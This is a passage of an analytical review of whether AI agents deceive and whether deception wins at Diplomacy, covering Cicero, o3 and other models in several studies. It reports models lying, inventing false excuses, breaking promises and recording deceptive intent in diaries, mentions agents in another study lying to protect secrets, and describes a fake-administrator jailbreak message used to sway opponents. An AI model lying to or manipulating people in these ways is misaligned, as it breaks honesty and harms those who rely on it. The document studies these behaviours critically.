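*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behavior, quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player and a co-author of Meta's Cicero paper. Zijlstra says that Cicero generally would not lie about what it was doing, but that it stopped writing to a player once it had decided to stab them or do something else that would annoy them. It generated honest messages, but a filter rejected them all because sending them would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero also sometimes went quiet when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested a plan that was worse for Cicero.

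This does not quite match Meta's published description, in which that filter removed at most three of eight candidate messages. Zijlstra may be describing the combined effect of several filters. The ones that screened for nonsense could have rejected many of the remaining messages, since the language model's training data contained few honest announcements of an attack and it may have written them badly. In either case, Meta had built Cicero in a way that led it to withhold information from the players who most needed it.

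Cicero's behavior on the next turn is worse for Meta's case. If Cicero was still working with the player it had let down, it would "quite often" begin by apologizing. It said that it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. This was false, because Cicero took account of every message it received and had preferred other orders. Zijlstra presumes that it picked up the excuse from human games, where people often say such things after a silence. That is plausible, since Brown and colleagues list the time since the last message among the language model's inputs. The filter that compared messages with Cicero's plan could not catch the excuse, because it only checked orders for the current turn.

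According to Zijlstra, the excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same player. People often accepted that there had been an honest mistake and kept cooperating, which left Cicero in a much better position than it would have been otherwise.

Zijlstra is working from memory and gives no counts. Even so, this is better evidence of deception in Park and colleagues' sense than most of their own examples, because Cicero repeatedly told the same falsehood and gained from it. Dharna and colleagues say that Cicero "learned to exploit" the negotiation phase, which suggests more purpose than its design allows. The filters caused the silence, and the silence then led the language model to produce an excuse that people use after silences. This combination could mislead players without anyone at Meta intending it to.

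Zijlstra had a similar experience with Diplodocus, Meta's agent for no-press Diplomacy, in which players send no messages. Zijlstra played Austria, and Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home centers, which players often see as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units when they did not need it, and he took this as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus immediately launched "a crippling attack". The support was a bluff if Diplodocus gave it only to lull him, but cooperation may have been its best option until he lowered his defenses. An observer cannot tell which from the moves alone, and the same problem arises with Cicero's broken agreements.

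### Opponents who did not know they faced a program

All of Cicero's league opponents also falsely believed that they were playing only against people, a belief that came from Meta's researchers rather than from Cicero. Meta did not tell the participants in any given game that one of the players was a program, although the webDiplomacy site tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of game include AI agents.

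Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players about Cicero during the league games. They wanted to find out whether it could pass as human, and they expected that players who knew about it would be biased for or against cooperating with it. In an earlier experiment with no-press Diplomacy, several players had said that they tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. After the league games, the team told all the participants, asked for their consent to publish the conversations, and gave them a way to contact the researchers.

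These are reasonable grounds for a blind test, but the secrecy made some of Cicero's falsehoods more believable. A player who knew that Cicero was a program would not have believed it had a girlfriend, and would have had good reason to doubt that it had missed a message. Brown and colleagues discuss the danger that similar technology could manipulate people, for example to defraud them. One safeguard they mention is requiring bots to disclose what they are. Cicero's opponents did not have this protection during play.

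### How much a few transcripts can prove

The examples are enough to show that Cicero misled people, and they make Meta's promotional description, "fundamentally honest", hard to defend. They are much weaker evidence of how often it did so. Park and colleagues report numerous cases of deception but don't give a number. Two of the four examples come from a single game, and the other two had already attracted attention elsewhere. Anyone who searches a long record for betrayals will find the striking ones, and Park and colleagues didn't make a matching list of the promises Cicero kept.

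The claim that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" needs evidence of how often it did so. Meta's claim that Cicero was "largely honest" also needs evidence of frequency, and a few examples of deception cannot refute it. The comparison with humans matters too, and USC Viterbi reports that human players were more deceptive than Cicero in later games.

The transcripts also cannot show that deception won games for Cicero. Park and colleagues write that it did in game 438141, where Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The deception may have helped, since a player who expects support in the North Sea has less reason to guard against an attack there. But Cicero averaged about twice its opponents' score over the whole league, so it would probably have had some lopsided wins anyway. To attribute this win to the false promise, we would need to know what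 orders England would have written without it, and whether Cicero would have beaten those too.

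## The case that Cicero won by tactics rather than talk

Wongkamjan and colleagues think that Cicero won because it chose better moves than its opponents, and that neither honesty nor deception had much to do with it. Jonathan May, a member of the team, told USC Viterbi that Cicero is good because it has "seen a whole lot of Diplomacy play and knows what moves to make". Meta and its critics disagree about whether Cicero was honest, but both assume that its messages did a lot to win its games.

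Cicero's design makes it plausible that tactics won its games. Its planner uses an adapted version of the method behind Diplodocus, Meta's agent for no-press Diplomacy, which Brown and colleagues say plays at an expert level. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus often gave up areas that humans would think vital and pushed into territory that was easier to defend. Copying this style helped him match its results for a long time. So an agent much like Cicero could play very well without sending a message. But nobody can talk in no-press games, and a silent player might do much worse against people who can make deals with one another.

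### How the team measured promises and persuasion

The team ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Across all games, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. Games typically ended after 14 movement turns. Each turn allowed ten minutes for negotiation, twice as long as in Meta's league. The human players came from Diplomacy forums, earned at least $70 per game, and knew that they would face a program but not which countries it was playing. Cicero sent 20,270 of the 27,665 messages.

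To compare messages with orders, the team used a parser that translates each message into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who is doing what to whom. After the team trained the parser on Diplomacy messages, its score on a standard measure of agreement with human annotations rose from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

A broken commitment is then a simple mismatch. If player i promises or agrees to an action a, and F_i is the set of orders that i finally submits, then

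BC(a, F_i) = 1 if a ∉ F_i, and 0 otherwise

Persuasion also depends on what the listener was planning before the talk began. If player i suggests an action b to player j, who had planned the orders I_j and finally submits F_j, then

Per(I_j, b, F_j) = 1 if b ∈ F_j and b ∉ I_j, and 0 otherwise

Suppose Germany plans to send its fleet from the Skagerrak to the North Sea. England suggests Sweden instead and promises to support the move, and Germany agrees. If Germany then orders the move to Sweden, England has persuaded Germany, and Germany has kept its word. If Germany attacks Norway instead, the persuasion has failed, and Germany has broken a commitment.

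Both formulas leave out things that matter in Diplomacy. Under the persuasion formula, England would get no credit if Germany had planned to enter Sweden from the start, even if the attack succeeded because of England's offer of support. The broken-commitment formula leaves out what the speaker meant. In one game, Germany asked France, a human player, to keep out of Burgundy. France agreed and marked the reply as truthful, but then moved into Burgundy.

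Broken commitments and lies overlapped very little. Experts reread 1,611 messages that people had sent and judged 16 of them deceptive. The senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies, along with 72 messages that the experts had not judged deceptive.

### Cicero against copies of itself

To find out whether talk helped Cicero win, the team had it play 180 games against copies of itself. In each game, they chose three of the seven copies at random and let them send messages, while the other four played silently. The three speakers used one of these kinds of message, with 60 games for each:

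- **Full language:** Cicero wrote messages as usual.
- **Moves only:** Only messages about game actions got through.
- **Random messages:** Each speaker sent messages picked at random from past games, where a player of the same country had written to the same recipient in the same year.

Wongkamjan and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the country played. Moves-only messages did best, adding 0.2 supply centers to a copy's final total compared with random messages (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 centers (2.0 to 3.6). The team notes that this is 14 times the effect of the best form of communication and sees it as support for the view that tactics drive Cicero's performance.

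The comparison with France is weaker evidence than it looks, because all seven copies had the same tactical skill and France's advantage came from its starting position, not from better play. The estimate of talk's effect is also imprecise. The experiment can't rule out a gain of 0.9 centers or a modest loss. With 34 centers and seven players, the average is just under five centers each, so a gain of 0.9 would be nearly a fifth.

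A more serious problem is that extra messages had little effect on copies of Cicero in the simulations by Brown and colleagues. Cicero discounts a message if its sender would gain by doing something other than what the message says, and because the copies share a planner, each can probably predict the others fairly well without messages. The imitation agents in those simulations were too easily persuaded by messages, and even silent agents with excellent strategy did poorly against them. Real people are probably somewhere in between, so the 180 games are a poor guide to how much Cicero gained by talking to people.

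### How Cicero behaved with people

In the 24 games with people, the software detected broken commitments in a smaller share of Cicero's messages than of humans' messages. Cicero was also less successful at persuading people.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Success rate of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
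| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero, although the players suspected Cicero of lying about twice as often as they suspected one another. If Cicero was worse than its opponents at both persuasion and deception, its wins must have come from something else, most likely tactics.

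The difference in broken commitments depends heavily on counting per message. Cicero sent more messages than its opponents, so each broken promise is a smaller share of its total. The counts between humans and Cicero are easier to compare directly because they come from the same pairs of players. Humans broke 63 commitments to Cicero and Cicero broke 53 to humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For someone deciding whether to trust Cicero in a game, the number of promises it is likely to break matters more than the number of other messages it sends. By that measure, Cicero was about as reliable as a human player.

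Errors in the software add to the uncertainty. In a test on 4,792 messages, it reported 39 broken commitments, of which experts confirmed 20. The 19 false alarms amount to 0.4 percent of the messages, more than half the rate of broken commitments measured in Cicero's messages to humans. If false alarms were equally common for people and Cicero, they would hide part of the true difference between them. But the software sometimes wrongly infers a move when a player agrees with a short answer such as "Sure". If people answered this way more often than Cicero did, the software would have overstated how often people broke their word.

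The study also has no count of Cicero's lies to compare with the 318 messages that human players marked as lies. The team logged Cicero's plans and could in principle have checked its messages against them, but used the plans only to measure persuasion. The finding that Cicero is "less deceptive" therefore covers only broken commitments.

The persuasion figures are more reliable, since the software's precision there was 0.81, but they may understate what Cicero achieved by talking. Cicero often suggests moves that its partner is likely to make anyway, and the formula doesn't count these as persuasion if the partner had already planned them. The players also knew, unlike Cicero's opponents in Meta's league, that a program was in the game, and they became good at spotting it, so some may have ignored its advice.

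Persuasion attempts that rarely succeed can still change many orders. Humans and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8 percent of their messages. Based on the rates in the table, Cicero changed a human's orders roughly 60 times over the 24 games, while humans changed Cicero's about 35 times. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that Cicero influenced people at least as much as they influenced it.

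May goes further and says that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". Humans who tried to persuade Cicero succeeded 8.6 percent of the time, which gives him some support. But Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which Cicero's moves depended heavily on which of three replies it received. Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 percent chance that England would retreat, so it withdrew its fleet and began moving its armies away from the coast. When England replied that it could not trust Cicero, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90 percent and attacked Edinburgh. When England demanded that Cicero also pull its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left the armies in place. Meta chose this example to illustrate the design, so it doesn't show how often Cicero reacts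 this strongly.

### What twenty wins out of 24 can show

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, and Wongkamjan and colleagues write that it "nearly always wins". But Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, or 59 percent. If every seat had the same chance of winning, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about once in a hundred tries. Cicero was therefore clearly stronger than its opponents, but it also won more games because it held more seats. It won from 20 percent of its seats. If people won the other four games, they won from 6 percent of theirs.

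People also played some countries more often than others, with 14 games as France, the strongest country, and only five as England, so it is fairer to compare humans and Cicero country by country. Cicero finished with more centers on average in all seven countries, with leads from 0.2 centers as Italy to 6.9 as Austria. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up with Cicero as Italy because Italy requires careful coordination of armies and fleets, and fall behind as Austria because it requires less. With so few games for each country, some of these gaps could be due to chance.

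The five-minute turns in Meta's league may also have favored Cicero. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued this in Communications of the ACM in 2022, reasoning that short turns presumably left less room for negotiation and that humans might still dominate in longer games. Cicero kept winning when Wongkamjan and colleagues doubled the time to ten minutes, which is some evidence against this view. But ten minutes is still short for a player who has to talk to six others and write orders for every unit, and serious negotiators might need hours or days to show their advantage.

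None of these results shows how much Cicero's tactics and its talk each contributed, because the version that played against people always had both. An agent can persuade less often than a human and still owe some of its wins to persuasion. To measure talk's contribution, researchers would need to test the same planner against people with its messages removed or restricted. Meta never tried this. In an appendix, Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a plan for five to ten further games in which Cicero could send people only messages about moves, but they give no results.

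### Evidence that talk helps among people

In the league games, Brown and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given before anyone wrote a message that turn. The final orders included more effective and better coordinated support between players than either those earlier orders or the orders of a no-press agent in the same positions. Pairs of humans coordinated better still. The comparison with Cicero's earlier orders is good evidence that talking was useful to Cicero, though Brown and colleagues did not measure how many centers or wins it added.

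*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) later tested Cicero's moves and messages separately by giving them to people as advice. The researchers ran 12 games with 41 human players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, they randomly assigned every player to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. They used a regression to estimate how each kind of advice affected the number of centers a player gained or lost that turn.

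Players who received suggested moves did slightly better, while those who received only suggested messages did worse. This fits the view that Cicero's strength is in its tactics. But players who received both did best, which suggests that Cicero's messages can help when they accompany its moves. For example, a message asking for support in Sweden is of little use to a player who doesn't see why Sweden is worth attacking.

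The effects were small, and players seldom followed the advice directly. Novices accepted 33 percent of the suggested moves and 6 percent of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6 and 3 percent. Gu and colleagues think reading the advice helped even when players rejected it. A suggested message might, for example, reveal which neighbor Cicero would have approached. So the experiment tests the value of seeing Cicero's messages more than that of sending them.

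Talk is also correlated with success in games between humans. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight kinds of negotiation in messages from webDiplomacy, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. All eight correlated with the number of centers a player gained that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, 0.24, which corresponds to about 6 percent of the variation in gains.

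Players who are doing well have more units and neighbors to discuss, so winning could lead to more negotiation rather than result from it. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centers, and found that the winners still negotiated more. This doesn't prove that negotiation caused the wins, since keen players may put more effort into both their messages and their moves. But the finding makes it risky to assume that talk matters as little among people as it did among copies of Cicero.

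### Why a few betrayals could still matter

A broken-commitment rate below 1 percent does not rule out the charge by Park and colleagues that Cicero was an expert liar, because the formula counts each broken promise as 1, whether it does the victim no harm or loses them the whole game. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat. If it broke one promise in each game, when an ally had left a border undefended, its rate would be about 0.5 percent, which is lower than its actual rate with humans.

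The software would also have struggled with most of the conduct that Park and colleagues describe. In one of the 24 games, Germany agreed with France to keep their border clear and then decided to move into the Ruhr. The software missed this because the agreement had emerged over a long conversation and it looked back only to the previous message. Cicero's abandoned demilitarized zone with England was a similar agreement. Cicero's promise to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea was conditional, and the parser could mistake a conditional promise for a definite one. The software would also have struggled with a false excuse for an earlier silence, because such an excuse doesn't involve a future move.

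Human players often deceive each other about things other than moves. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted the 842 messages that players had marked as lies in an earlier set of 12 human games. Only 286, about a third, were about moves. Others included false declarations of loyalty, false excuses and attempts to withhold information. If Cicero's deception followed a similar pattern, a count of broken promises about moves would miss most of it.

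They also propose a way to estimate how much a deceptive proposal is worth to the player who makes it:

U_3 = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

The deceiver is j and the victim is i. The deceiver secretly plans the action a_j and talks the victim into playing â_i instead of a_i, the action the victim would otherwise have played. The function u_j is Cicero's estimate of the deceiver's future score. In the North Sea case, the formula would compare Cicero's prospects if England relied on the promise with its prospects if England guarded against an attack. The team uses this value to help flag suspicious proposals but does not add up what Cicero gained from its betrayals.

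## The case that deception wins among language models playing Diplomacy

In June 2025 Alex Duffy launched AI Diplomacy, a contest in which general-purpose language models play full-press Diplomacy against one another. Duffy wrote in Every that the models that did best "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". Meta's team had said that strong players seldom lie because lies destroy trust. If Duffy is right, the opposite is true when all the players are language models.

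The best evidence for this view is the contrast between OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of the 18 models. o3 won far more often than any other model. According to the team's launch post on Product Hunt, it won by "lying and backstabbing", while Claude "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". Both were among their makers' strongest models at the time, so it isn't obvious that Claude lost because it was less capable.

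### The coalition against Germany

In one game described in a newsletter from Every (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, looked as if it might win. o3 organized the other powers into a coalition to stop Germany but secretly protected Germany from elimination, presumably because a surviving Germany kept the rest of the coalition busy. At the last moment, o3 turned on its partners and won.

Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), which misnames o3 as ChatGPT 3.0, adds details that may come from the same game. Claude began as Gemini's ally. o3 persuaded Claude to change sides by offering a four-way draw, then betrayed it, eliminated it and won. If the offer was false from the start, the lie greatly helped o3, because it deprived Gemini of an ally and left Claude dependent on o3.

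Firstpost also reports that o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". The models in AI Diplomacy keep these diaries between turns, and the other players can't read them. An entry like this is stronger evidence of a lie than anything critics found in Cicero's transcripts, because it records an intention to mislead. But o3 wrote it after the event, and a language model describing its past conduct may give a motive it didn't have at the time. The plan o3 recorded before sending the message would be better evidence.

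In another game, o3 played Italy and told Gemini, again playing Germany, that they were allies while it worked toward Germany's downfall. According to Every, o3 kept up different false stories for different players over more than 40 game years, or more than 80 movement turns. Cicero could not have done this because it planned one turn at a time.

### How many games lie behind the claim

The team's own descriptions are vague about the number of games. Every's newsletter mentions dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each, and the launch post mentions "countless games". The only exact figure, 15, comes from Firstpost. Fifteen games have 105 seats, so if the 18 models had shared them equally, each would have played about six times. None of these accounts gives the number of games each model played or the countries it drew, even though France is a much better draw than Italy.

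Models also did well in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro won a game by building alliances and then attacking very quickly. DeepSeek's R1 came close to winning more than once and was known for open threats ("Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight"), which can be bluffs but are unlikely to make a neighbor feel safe.

Claude may have lost because it was reluctant to attack, rather than because it refused to lie. A player can attack an ally without lying, by declining to promise a lasting alliance or by ending one openly first. Andrew Goff, the expert who worked on Cicero, recommends admitting to attacks. Only one player can win outright, so a player who never turns on a partner will seldom reach 18 centers, whether or not it lies. Every says that the Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat. The contest included no version of Claude that told the truth and attacked freely,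 so it is hard to tell how much honesty contributed to the defeats.

### Twenty games as France

Duffy and six co-authors published a more controlled study, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, in March 2026. Each model they tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and the games stopped after the in-game year 1925. Because every tested model had the same country and opponents, differences in results depend more on the model and less on luck. The system prompt gave each model the goal of 18 centers and tips such as "Expand aggressively". It contained no instruction for or against lying.

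*Democratizing Diplomacy* scores each game as follows:

Game score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win)

- Y_alive is the year in which the player was eliminated, or the final year if it survived.
- SC is the number of supply centers it held in that year.
- W is 1 if the player won and 0 if it did not.
- Y_max is the last year of the game, and Y_win is the year of the win. A winner therefore gets a point for every year it had to spare.

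The published scores make sense if years count from 1900. A player eliminated in 1910 then scores 10, one that survives to 1925 with ten centers scores 35, and one that wins with 18 centers in 1915 scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Survival alone is worth 25 points, so a player that ends the game with 17 centers gets 42, one point less than a player that wins with 18 in the final year. A high average therefore does not necessarily mean many wins.

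o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. Mistral Small scored 31.1. The top scores have margins of error of about three points either way, so the order of the first few models is uncertain. Claude Opus 4 does not appear in the published table of scores.

o3's first place agrees with the result of Duffy's contest, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. Scores in the study correlate at 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. o3 had the highest Arena rating of the 12 models in the table as well. It was also better at the mechanics of Diplomacy. Most models wrote more invalid orders as their armies grew, while o3's error rate barely rose. A model that is better at reasoning in general could win more games and also tell more elaborate lies, without the lies being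 the reason it wins.

### How often four models broke their promises

To measure reliability, the researchers took eight games for each of four models and used two instances of GPT-4o as judges. The first judge looked for promises in the messages France sent and sorted them into four types:

- **Neutrality:** staying out of a conflict.
- **Defense:** non-aggression pacts and promises of protection.
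- **Offense:** joint attacks.
- **Support:** backing another power's units.

When there were several candidate promises, the researchers selected the one the first judge was most confident about. The second judge compared it with France's next orders to decide whether France had kept it. The betrayal rate is the share of promises broken.

| Model | Neutrality | Defense | Offense | Support | All promises |
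|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

The totals for Qwen3 and Mistral Small are estimates based on how often each model made each type of promise. Cicero's much lower rate of 0.76 percent isn't directly comparable because it was a share of all messages, most of which contained no promises.

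Kimi K2's mix of promises explains little of its high rate of breaking them. It promised joint attacks far more often than the other models did (48 percent of its promises), and models often break such promises. But with Gemini's mix, Kimi K2 would still have broken about 48 percent of its promises.

Some of Kimi K2's breaches were clearly deliberate. In one game described in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, it played France and threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied with all of France's demands, and a French army took up a position in Tuscany. France attacked anyway in Spring 1908. In its diary, Kimi K2 described the army in Tuscany as "positioned to threaten Italy" and planned to move it to Rome.

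Kimi K2 was the victim of such a bargain when it played Turkey against o3's Russia. o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Kimi K2 agreed, although it could have defended itself. Russia took Constantinople and then attacked Ankara, and by Fall 1905 Turkey had been eliminated. The false assurance helped o3 because it persuaded Kimi K2 to give up a defensible position. But it worked only because Kimi K2 accepted terms that an experienced human player would probably have refused.

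### Why many of these betrayals may be failures

*Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the pattern in the table reflects the models' understanding of strategy, with models keeping promises that demand little and breaking those that would limit their freedom. A simpler possible explanation is that the models often leave units where they are, which keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise to attack or support. Under the basic prompt, 59 percent of Mistral Small's orders were holds, so it would have broken many promises of joint attacks just by being passive.

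Supporting an ally is also difficult for the models. The prompt for writing orders lists each unit's legal moves and the ways it can support the player's own units, but the model has to work out for itself how to support other powers' units. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of orders, depending on the model. If a model repeatedly failed to produce a usable order, the software substituted a hold. The second judge's instructions count "not providing promised support" as a breach and make no exception for a model that tried. The judge could therefore record a betrayal when a model meant to help but wrote the order in the wrong format.

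A model could also forget a promise and break it unintentionally. It writes a summary after each negotiation and, according to the prompt, will not see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so it may forget any promise it leaves out of the summary.

The first judge's instructions define promises very loosely, including phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should...", conditional offers, and general statements about future cooperation. The second judge then checks only the next set of orders, so a remark such as "We should take Munich next year" could count as a promise and then as a betrayal before it was due.

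To check the judging, the researchers compared three versions of the GPT-4o judge on 50 messages. The versions agreed 84 percent of the time, but most of that agreement could have come from chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.5 and p_o of 0.84 imply that p_e was about 0.68. The judges' agreement was therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The judges were also three copies of one model set to different levels of randomness, so they may share mistakes that a human judge would catch.

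The game logs should contain better evidence of lying, because the summary prompt requires each model to state which moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". A private note that the model does not intend to keep a promise would distinguish a lie from a botched order, but the betrayal rates are calculated without these notes. The second judge also had to label each breach as opportunistic, strategic, made under pressure or chaotic, but the published table does not list these types separately.

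Even if every breach were deliberate, the four models' results would not show that betrayal wins. Kimi K2 broke the most promises and scored 40.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest and scored 39.5, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Mistral Small broke more promises than Gemini and scored eight points lower. The researchers say that no one diplomatic style worked better than the others. The study gives no betrayal rates for o3 or Claude Opus 4, the two models that provide the main evidence for the claim that deception wins.

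### Lies and apologies to a hostile alliance

A separate experiment tested persuasion more directly, starting from a Spring 1920 position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve these relationships, and the researchers told it whether to use reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness or a "jailbreak". They ran 20 trials of each method. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played Turkey in different trials, and Mistral Small played the other six powers. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

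Lies succeeded 11 percent of the time. Lies and sincere apologies did much better than reason, empathy and fairness, which had almost no effect. A jailbreak did best, succeeding 31 percent of the time. It was a fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey Turkey and reply, "Yes, my liege."

This is a real experiment on deception, because the same models faced the same position and only the method changed. It supports the view that lying can beat honest argument, at least against Mistral Small. But apologies were also effective, so a negotiator did not have to lie to make progress. Those apologies may not have been sincere, however, since the models were instructed to make them. The jailbreak was deceptive, but it exploited a weakness in how a language model handles commands rather than the trust between allies that Diplomacy players usually abuse.

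The experiment also stopped before any lie could have consequences. Success meant that Mistral Small changed its label for a relationship, sometimes only from "enemy" to "unfriendly". The researchers did not measure whether the other powers then ordered different moves, whether they discovered the lie, or whether Turkey survived longer.

### The effect of removing talk

When the researchers reran the benchmark for o3 and Kimi K2 without messages, o3's lead grew. It led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points when the models could talk, a lead that could easily be chance (p = 0.79). If o3 won by manipulating others, it should have lost some of its advantage when nobody could send messages.

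The researchers had expected something like this. Other players reported unusually good relations with o3, even when it had a large army, and the researchers suspected that these relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, loyalty, or at least its agreements, held o3 back, which is hard to reconcile with its reputation as a master manipulator. Alternatively, talk may have helped Kimi K2 catch up, perhaps because it was more willing to break its word.

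Neither reading is secure. o3's lead changed by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 calculated from the two p-values, so the change could easily be chance. The comparison also gives only the gap between the models, so we can't tell from it whether messages raised or lowered either model's own score. It does support the claim that o3 was a strong tactician when it had no opportunity to lie.

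### Agents that improve by playing

Lying might become more useful as agents gain experience. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns by playing against copies of itself, without human game records. Before writing a message, the agent works through a list of questions, including whether the other player is lying and whether "it is necessary to deceive" them. Deception is therefore part of the agent's design rather than something it discovered. The agent also tracks how truthful each player has been.

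*Richelieu* tested its agent against Cicero in games where one agent controlled three countries and the other four. Its agent won 6.8 percent of its seats to Cicero's 6.0 percent in one arrangement, and 6.7 percent to 6.1 percent in the other. With about 1,000 games, the usual number in these tests, leads this small could be luck.

Guan and colleagues also added the agent's components one at a time. Adding the negotiation module raised its win rate against Cicero from 3.3 to 3.8 percent and cut the share of games in which it was eliminated from 65 to 57 percent. Sub-goal planning, added earlier, had raised the win rate by 2.6 points, while memory and self-play, added later, raised it by 1.4 and 1.5 points. So negotiation seems to have helped *Richelieu* more with surviving than with winning. The module combines honest proposals, lie detection and deception, and the team did not test a version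 that negotiated without deceiving.

Later work on Diplomacy agents leaves the same gap. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to choose moves, not to negotiate. Li and colleagues trained models on 18,420 messages from turns in which human players had gained centers. The models' negotiating style became more human, but the study did not test whether they won more games. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) tests agents that build up reusable skills, and in Diplomacy they play against GPT-5.4. It reports how many centers the agents held, country by country, which does not measure how honestly they got them.

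Newer models have also played other games that reward deception. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes tournaments in poker and Werewolf, a party game in which hidden enemies pretend to be friends. *Age of LLM* (2026) is closer to Diplomacy. It had 15 models play a two-player war game in which opponents could send each other non-binding messages. Near the end, 28 percent of the losing players' messages were bluffs, meaning threats they could not carry out. The models also seldom mentioned that they were building silos, although they announced more ordinary actions much more often. They may have withheld this information deliberately or just forgotten to mention it. GPT-5.5, the top model, was undefeated in its seven matches, and *Age of LLM* attributes its success to consistency. Bluffing in this game looks more like a sign of desperation than a way to win, but a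 two-player game offers no alliances to exploit.

### An experiment that would test the claim

No published experiment appears to have tested whether lying makes a language model win more often at full-press Diplomacy. A simple test would have the same model play the same country against the same opponents, instructed to be honest in half the games and free to say anything in the other half.

The honest instructions should forbid the model from saying things it believes are false or making promises it does not intend to keep, and require it to warn an ally if it changes its plans while there is still time. They should also explicitly allow it to attack anyone, refuse to answer questions and keep secrets. Otherwise the honest version might become as peaceful as Claude, and the experiment would measure how much pacifism hurts the model's results. *Democratizing Diplomacy* shows how much the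 wording could matter. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the original prompts, and nine of ten with prompts rewritten to demand aggressive play.

Researchers would also have to check that the model meant to be honest actually was. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents working for employees had to keep certain information confidential, and some lied to protect it. Adding a paragraph that asked for honesty made no real difference, with 28 agents making false claims compared with 30 before. One agent recognized that a statement would contradict what its employee had written, then reasoned that "it's not a lie". In Diplomacy, researchers could compare each message with the intentions in the model's private summaries.

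Two experiments outside Diplomacy have a similar design. *Evolving Deception* (2026) compares agents in competitive bidding under instructions that allow deception and instructions that do not mention it. For the five models whose results can be compared, win rates under the two sets of instructions differ by at most four percentage points. But the agents deceived in at least 84 percent of cases under either set, so there was no honest group to compare them with.

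*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) varies honesty more successfully, by steering a sales agent's internal activity to make it more or less honest while it talks to the same simulated buyer for three rounds. Greater honesty generally reduced sales, and the most dishonest version sold more. This is causal evidence that deception can be profitable, but the setting favors deception because the buyer had no time to discover the lie, no other seller to turn to and no way to retaliate. In Diplomacy, a player caught lying may face retaliation from several neighbors the following year.

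For that reason, the Diplomacy test would have to run for whole games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* includes a cheaper method, which replays one important turn many times, but this would measure a lie's immediate benefit without most of the later harm to the liar. The opponents should also include stronger models than Devstral-Small, and perhaps people, because lies work best against players who believe them.

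The experiment would be fairly cheap. The scores of o3 and Kimi K2 varied by roughly eight points from game to game, so 20 games per version would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of about seven points or more. Detecting a three-point difference would take around 100 games per version. The 20-game benchmark cost $250 to run with o3, so the 200 games would cost about $2,500 against the same weak opponents, and more against better ones.

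## Whether human players can spot a lie or a machine

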